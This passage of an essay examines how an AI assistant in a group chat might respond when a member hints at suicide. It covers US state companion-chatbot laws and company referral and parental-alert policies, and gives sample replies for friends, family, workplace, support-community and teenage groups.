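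The human review would be valuable, but the pause could work badly in a group. If Sam's second message paused the AI for everyone, the AI would stop answering just when Jo asked it what to do. A law like this should let the AI keep helping the other members while a person reviews what Sam wrote.

### Whether a group assistant is a companion chatbot

This matters to Sam only if the laws cover the AI in his chat. California's definition includes an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature contrasts products marketed as companions with general ones such as ChatGPT. But the definition depends on what a system can do, not how the company sells it, so Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, think it probably also covers some general-purpose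 chatbots.

On that reading, Mico could well count as a companion chatbot, since it has a name and a memory and joins in without being asked. Meta AI in WhatsApp is a less clear case because it answers in a group only when called. The hobbyist who built a bot for a text group could conceivably count as an operator too, since California's definition covers any "person" who makes a companion chatbot platform available.

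New York's definition is narrower. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, the system must be designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship in all three of these ways: remembering earlier interactions to personalise later ones, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about the user's personal matters. An AI that remembers birthdays but never asks how people feel may fall outside it. Awkwardly, a company could therefore bring its assistant under the law by teaching it to check on people like Sam.

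Chatbot laws mostly exempt work assistants. New York excludes systems that a business uses solely for internal purposes or employee productivity, and California excludes bots used only for purposes such as business operations. Adam's Law separately exempts employers that provide a chatbot only to their staff. But Hawaii's law has no business exception, and five states cover any bot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for some uses. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reported that technology companies are seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products.

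The laws fit group chats badly, even for an AI that qualifies. New York's protocol covers suicidal thoughts that a user expresses "to the AI companion", but Sam was writing to his friends. California's has no such phrase, but it still applies only if Sam is a "user", which is debatable if he has never spoken to the AI. Both laws require the AI to notify the user but don't specify whether the notification must be private. A short public reply that includes the crisis line would probably satisfy both, since Sam would see it.

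Neither law clearly requires anything when Jo asks for help. She is a user, but the suicidal thoughts she describes aren't hers.

### What companies tell the police and parents

Since the laws require referral rather than a police report, whether an adult like Sam is reported to the police depends mostly on company policy. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) described a system that draws much the same distinction as *Tarasoff*. When the system detects that a user is planning to harm others, a small team reviews the conversation and may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases, "given the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions".

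That reason is weaker in a group chat, though it doesn't follow that the police are the right people to read Sam's message next.

In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that escalated suicide or self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly to human support. OpenAI has since launched Trusted Contact, which can alert a person the user has chosen. OpenAI can also alert parents with linked accounts when it detects signs of serious distress in a teenager. A report in October found failures in the parental alerts, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

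OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave no baseline for that number. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that OpenAI gave no breakdown. The announcement was about violence and weapons, so most of the referrals probably concerned threats to others. But nobody outside the company can tell whether any were about suicide, how many were false alarms, or what the police did. OpenAI plans to start publishing regular safety reports in early 2027, and those would be a good place for these details.

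### Whether an AI should have to report

The best argument for a legal duty is that companies already make these decisions privately, under rules they can change whenever they like. A law could set one threshold for everyone, require a trained person to check each case, and protect companies that report in good faith. It could also stop Sam's chance of getting help from depending on which app his friends chose.

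One precedent for making technology companies report is the federal law that requires online services to notify the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children when they learn of apparent child sexual abuse material. But those companies already have the evidence, whereas a report about Sam would rest on a prediction. The law also doesn't require services to search for such material, so a company can reduce what it has to report by searching less. A duty based on what companies know about suicide risk could have the same effect, and might encourage them to build chats they can't read.

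The number of reports would also be a problem. NPR estimates that a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. If OpenAI reported one in a hundred of them, authorities around the world would get 10,000 reports a week. OpenAI made about 200 referrals in a quarter, or about 15 a week. If the law punished companies for missed cases but not for false alarms, they would also have good reason to report too much. Child protection agencies in the United States already have a similar problem, since most of their investigations don't confirm abuse. People who expect to be reported may also stop saying how they feel.

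Crisis lines sometimes override a caller's wishes, but only after a counsellor has talked to the caller. An AI company under a reporting duty might have only a message and an account name. The Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* warns that legal mandates in different places may contradict each other or lack evidence. A duty to report suicidal adults would lack evidence.

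The case for a duty to act is stronger when someone threatens an identifiable person, because warning that person may protect them. Such a duty seems reasonable if a trained person reviews each threat first. For children, notifying a parent is a sensible default, with an exception, as in Adam's Law, when the parent may be the danger.

For an adult like Sam, lawmakers should require a good referral, not a report. Saltz and Leibowicz note that giving someone a crisis number isn't a safety plan. They cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which a "warm handoff", where a provider connects the person directly to further care, worked much better than an electronic referral. A law could require companies to offer that connection to anyone who wants it. It could also cover users who are worried about someone else, so that when Jo asks what to do about Sam at one in the morning,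 the AI has to help her reach someone who knows what to do.

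## The same message in five kinds of group

Sam could have sent the same sentence to his family, his colleagues, an online support community or, if he were fifteen, his classmates. The AI should respond differently in each group because different people would be reading. The sample messages below are untested illustrations, and "[number]" stands for the phone number of a local crisis line.

### Adult friends

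In the friends' chat, the AI answers to all nine members, or in practice to whichever of them last told it to be quiet. The friend who lives nearest can help soonest. Being exposed would probably cost Sam some embarrassment and a few weeks of people being careful around him. The friends have to make any handoff themselves, so the AI should ask one of them to do it. If Jo was posting ten minutes ago, it could write:

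> Sam, I'm taking that message seriously. If you're thinking about suicide, you can call or text [number] now. Jo, since you're up, could you ring him?

If Sam opens a private chat, the AI can ask him directly:

> The others can't see this chat. When you wrote that they won't have to worry about you after this week, were you thinking about suicide?

If the product had trusted contacts and Sam had named Jo, she might get this alert:

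> Sam chose you as someone to contact if he might be at risk. Please ring him now. I can't share what he told me. You don't have to handle this alone, and [number] can advise you too.

Sam might then say he was joking, or he might say he has a plan for tonight and later stop answering. The four positions would respond roughly like this:

| Position | Sam says he was joking | Sam says he has a plan for tonight | After that, Sam stops answering |
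|---|---|---|---|
| Talk privately | Ask him once more, in private | Keep talking to him until a person reaches him | Tell the group and get someone to him |
| Answer in the open | Accept it in one line, and let Jo ring anyway | Give each friend who is awake a job | Send the nearest friend, and have another call emergency services |
| Bring in a human | Have someone talk to him tonight | Seek his agreement, then get emergency help without it if he refuses | Get emergency help at once |
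| Contact no one without consent | Take him at his word and leave the number | Offer to call someone, but tell nobody outside the chat unless he agrees | Make an exception only if he may be unable to decide; the strictest would make none |

The positions are closest if Sam says he was joking, since none of them involves sending the police. Thorn and colleagues advise taking a post seriously even if the person posted it as a joke. Eight people's reactions might also have startled Sam into calling it a joke. The AI can't tell whether he was joking, and it shouldn't question him in front of everyone. It could write, "Thanks for saying so, Sam. The number's there if you ever want it." Jo should still ring, and the AI could check in with him privately the next day if the product allows it.

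A plan for tonight changes the answer, because the AI should now treat the danger as imminent. Thorn and colleagues say that getting someone help matters more than any promise to keep a secret. They advise asking the person's permission before calling emergency services, or at least telling them about the call, but not waiting if the person refuses help or there is no time. The AI could write:

> Sam, please call emergency services now, or tell Jo she can do it for you. Jo, ring him and stay on the line. If he refuses help or doesn't pick up, call emergency services and give them his address.

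The four positions divide here over whether the AI should tell Jo to call after Sam has said no. All four would offer Sam a crisis line and a person to talk to, and none could stop Jo from calling. But telling her to call would help arrange a visit Sam refused, so people who would contact no one without consent would have the AI leave the decision to her. If Sam has stated a plan for tonight, the AI should probably still ask her to call, because she can talk to him first and may learn something that changes her mind.

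If Sam then goes silent, the AI can no longer ask what he wants. He may have put his phone down, but after what he wrote, his friends shouldn't assume so. One should call emergency services while another goes to his flat, if it's safe to do so. But if he goes silent after only the first message, he may simply be asleep, since it's one in the morning. Jo should keep ringing and try to find someone who can look in on him, but it would be too early to call the police.

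### A family

In a family chat, Sam's message reaches his parents, his sister Nina, an aunt and a fourteen-year-old cousin. Being exposed here could harm him more than it would among friends, because he may live in his parents' house or depend on their money, and they may still bring this up in ten years. The AI probably belongs to the relative who set it up, and that relative may expect it to report back. But if Sam is an adult, paying for the subscription doesn't give his father a right to see Sam's private chats.

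Whoever is at home with him can help soonest. If he has moved out, that may be a flatmate who isn't in the chat but whose number Nina has. The AI shouldn't assume that his mother is the best person to ring, since he may have written the message straight after a row with her. It should also try to prevent five relatives from ringing at once:

> Sam, I'm taking that seriously. If you're thinking about suicide, [number] is open now. Could just one person ring Sam, so he isn't juggling calls? Nina, can you?

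In private, it could ask Sam:

> Are you having thoughts of suicide? Who in the family would you most like to hear from? If there's anyone you'd rather not hear from, you can tell me that too.

His parents may need more help with what to say than his friends do. La Sala, Sabo and colleagues (2023), in *#chatsafe for parents and carers*, give advice for the families of people aged 12 to 25. They suggest staying calm, asking directly about suicide, and listening without rushing to solve the problem. They also suggest agreeing on a time to talk again. If the young person isn't ready, the parent can say that they'll come back to it later. That is good advice for a bad month, but riskier on a night when Sam has hinted at a deadline. If his mother asks the AI privately what to do, it could write:

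> Ask him directly whether he's thinking about suicide, and let him finish before you answer. You don't need a solution tonight. If he says yes, stay with him and ring [number] together.

The cousin has read everything too, and an adult should check on her in the morning.

### A workplace channel

In a work channel, the readers may include Sam's manager and someone competing with him for a promotion. The AI answers to the employer, which may keep the messages. Perhaps nobody in the channel knows where he lives, but human resources (HR) probably has an emergency contact for him. HR or an on-call manager is therefore the most useful person to hand the situation to, if either is on duty.

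British employers have fairly clear guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. *Information Sharing in Mental Health Emergencies at Work* (2024) defines a mental health emergency as a situation in which an employer believes that a person's mental health puts them or somebody else in serious danger. The employer should then promptly share whatever is necessary and proportionate with the emergency services or health professionals. It may also contact the worker's next of kin or emergency contact, but perhaps with less detail, because it may not know what that relationship is like. In one example, a manager gives the emergency services a full account, but the emergency contact hears only that the manager is seriously concerned, which services are involved and how to reach them.

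The ICO also says an employer must tell workers in advance that it may share their information in an emergency. It suggests letting workers name a separate contact for mental health emergencies, which would suit someone whose usual contact is a parent he doesn't confide in.

According to the ICO's *When can we share workers' health information?*, an employer shouldn't normally need to disclose a worker's health information to other workers, except those who need it for their jobs. Sam told the channel himself, but if the company's AI summarises his message the next day for a colleague who missed it, the employer may be sharing his health information more widely.

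American law may protect Sam less than he expects. Equip for Equality's *Confidentiality Requirements under the ADA* (2018) explains that the confidentiality rule in the Americans with Disabilities Act covers health information an employer gets by asking a medical question or requiring an examination. The rule doesn't cover what an employee volunteers, so it probably wouldn't cover Sam's post.

His answer to a follow-up question might not be confidential either. In one case, an employer emailed an absent worker to ask what was going on, and he replied that he had a migraine. The court held that the email wasn't a medical inquiry because the employer hadn't already known he was ill. Sam's employer would know something after reading his post, so a question about it might count as a medical inquiry. Other laws may also protect him. Still, an AI that belongs to his employer shouldn't draw out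 health details while he assumes they are confidential.

An employer might also overreact by suspending Sam over one veiled late-night message, which warrants a phone call instead. Winston & Strawn's *Employer Who Believed Employee Was Suicidal May Be Liable* (2012) describes a woman with depression who told her supervisor that an early shift was exhausting her and making her really depressed. A court let her disability claim continue even though the employer had presented evidence that she was a threat to herself. Fisher Phillips' *EEOC explains workplace rights for employees with mental health conditions* reports that the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, says an employer needs objective evidence of a significant safety risk, not stereotypes, before removing someone from a job for safety reasons.

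The CIPD, a British professional body for HR, expects managers to be supportive, help with the work side and direct people to professional help, so Sam's manager doesn't have to become his counsellor. *Suicide and the workplace* (Roodhouse, 2025) introduces BS 30480, a voluntary standard and the UK's first on suicide in the workplace. The guide recommends that staff ask directly, listen, point the person to help and call the emergency services if necessary.

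In the other groups, the AI's public reply should mention suicide. At work, that could attach the word to Sam in front of his boss. If the AI can message him directly, it should save the word for there:

> Sam, I've seen your message and I'm writing to you directly. If anyone here wants to talk to someone outside work tonight, [number] is open.

The direct message could then be plain about both suicide and privacy:

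> Are you having thoughts of suicide? Before you answer, you should know that the company may be able to read this chat. You can call or text [number] from your own phone instead. If you'd like someone at work to know, you can tell me who.

If the AI can't write to him privately, it should mention suicide in the channel after all, because a reply that Sam doesn't understand protects nobody. An alert to the on-call manager, who can already see the channel, might read:

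> Sam's message at 1:04 may mean he is in danger. Please ring him now. If you think he's at risk of serious harm and you can't reach him, call emergency services, then his emergency contact. Please don't discuss his health with the team.

Colleagues who read the message may need support too. Littler, an American employment law firm, advises employers to check on a coworker who has heard about someone's suicidal thoughts, without revealing anything about that person's medical condition.

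### A moderated support community

In an online support community, Sam's readers could be thousands of strangers, some of them suicidal. They may understand him better than his friends and reply within minutes, but nobody can go to his home. If he uses a pseudonym, the exposure does him little harm at work or at home. The bigger risk is that a clumsy moderator removes him from the one place where he talks about this.

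The AI answers to the moderators, and they are also the handoff. Thorn and colleagues advise them to plan how they will respond to members at risk of suicide and to explain that plan to everyone. They also recommend displaying helplines prominently and telling members when to expect a reply from a moderator. An AI can use all of this:

> Thank you for posting, Sam. If you're thinking about suicide, you can reach someone now through the crisis lines pinned above. I'm an AI, and I've alerted the moderators, the next of whom is due online at seven. You can message me privately before then, but please don't wait for a moderator or me if you might act on these thoughts.

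If Sam writes back privately, the AI should ask about suicide and also where he is:

> Are you thinking about suicide tonight? If you tell me which country you're in, I can find a crisis line that works there. You don't have to give me your name.

The alert can quote Sam, unlike one to a trusted contact, because the moderators can already read his post:

> A member may be at risk of suicide. At 1:04 he posted "won't have to worry about me after this week". He gives a rough time but hasn't stated a plan. I've replied publicly and he hasn't answered. I don't know what country he's in. Please contact him as soon as you see this.

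Some communities hold posts until a moderator approves them, an approach Thorn and colleagues suggest considering. This keeps dangerous details away from other members, but Sam's message could sit in the queue all night with only the AI reading it. These communities should let the AI answer him privately and wake a moderator.

### A chat between teenagers

If Sam and his eight friends are all fifteen, one of them could spread his message around the school by nine in the morning. The people who could help him soonest are probably his family, asleep down the hall, and none of them is in the chat. The AI answers to the group, but it also has to follow its maker's rules for minors and may answer to a parent who has linked an account.

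Thorn and colleagues firmly advise that an under-18 who learns that someone may be at risk should tell at least one trusted adult, even if asked to keep it secret. That adult can then give support or take over. The guide's examples of trusted adults include parents, siblings, other relatives, teachers and clinicians.

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) points the same way. It sets out four commitments for users aged 13 to 17:

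- put their safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals
- encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help
- treat them neither as small children nor as adults
- be open about what to expect

The model should also take extra care when a teenager asks it to keep unsafe behaviour secret. If Sam asks the AI to promise not to tell anyone, it should tell him, before he says more, that it can't promise that. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that ChatGPT shouldn't imply to teenagers that it has feelings. Thorn and colleagues suggest telling the person that you care, so in this group his friends should be the ones to say that.

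The public reply might be:

> Sam, I'm taking that seriously. If you're thinking about suicide, [number] is open now, and please wake an adult you feel safe with. Everyone else, tell an adult you trust tonight, even if someone asks you not to. Please don't share Sam's message with anyone who can't help.

In private, the AI could write:

> Are you thinking about suicide? Is there an adult nearby you feel safe with? It doesn't have to be a parent. If it's hard to say out loud, you could show them what you wrote.

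### What parental alerts cover

Some companies can now alert a parent. When ChatGPT detects that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, trained staff review the case and notify the parent whose account is linked to the teenager's if they see signs of acute distress. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that some alerts will be false but argues that this is better than staying silent. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, the parent can't read the chats and gets only the information needed to support the teenager's safety.

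Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes a similar system for parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account. A person reviews every chat the system flags, and the parent gets an alert even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. Google hasn't released such a feature but may be preparing one. Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, found text for it in the code of Google's Android app. They wonder whether telling teenagers about the alerts will stop some from confiding.

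A low threshold is easier to defend here than for police visits, because a false alarm usually leads to an awkward talk with a parent. But Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services when an adult or teenager seems to be at imminent risk in a chat with Meta AI. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in 2025. OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* also says the company will contact the authorities if harm to a teenager is imminent and it can't reach the parents.

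These alerts depend on what a teenager tells the AI, and Sam was writing to his friends. If Jo pastes his message into her own chat and asks for advice, a careless system could alert Jo's parents about Jo. They might still be useful, since they could ring Sam's. For a home that a reviewer has no reason to think unsafe, an alert might read:

> Something Sam wrote tonight suggests he may be thinking about suicide. Please go to him now. Ask him about it calmly, and listen before you try to fix anything. If he may be in immediate danger, call emergency services and stay with him.

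### When a parent is the danger

Suppose Sam told the group last month that his stepfather hits him. An alert to his stepfather could put him in more danger, and even if the alert went to his mother, she might read it aloud in front of his stepfather. Neither OpenAI's help page nor Meta's announcement describes an exception for an unsafe parent, although California's Adam's Law will include one from July 2027. ChatGPT links a teenager to only one parent at a time. If that parent is his stepfather, Sam can unlink the account, but his stepfather will get a notification.

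A company should let teenagers name another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, without telling the parent. If there are signs of abuse, the reviewer should hold the parental alert and contact the named adult or child protection services instead. If Sam is in immediate danger, the reviewer should call emergency services and tell them about the stepfather, so they don't simply hand Sam back to him.

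The AI in the group should say "an adult you feel safe with" to every teenager, whatever it knows about their home. If it said "your parents" to everyone except Sam, his friends might guess why. If Jo asks privately what to do, it could write:

> Tell an adult you trust now, even if you have to wake them. Choose someone outside Sam's home, and tell them what he said about his stepfather. If he's hurt or might be soon, call emergency services first. Sam may be angry that you told someone, but you shouldn't keep this secret.

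| Group | First reply to the group | Private step | Handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult friends | Mention suicide, give the crisis line, ask one friend to ring | Ask Sam directly if he opens a chat | The friend who can reach him, who calls emergency services if danger is imminent |
| Family | The same, with only one relative ringing | Ask whom he wants to hear from | That relative, or a flatmate who is nearer |
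| Workplace | Say a direct message is coming, and keep his health out of the channel | Warn him that the employer may read the chat, then ask | On-call manager or HR, then emergency services or his emergency contact as needed |
| Support community | Point to the crisis lines and say when a moderator is due | Ask about suicide and his country | Moderator, who can contact the police if danger is imminent |
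| Teenagers | Give the crisis line and tell everyone to involve a trusted adult | Ask which adult he feels safe with | That adult, or a parent if home is safe; emergency services if danger is imminent |
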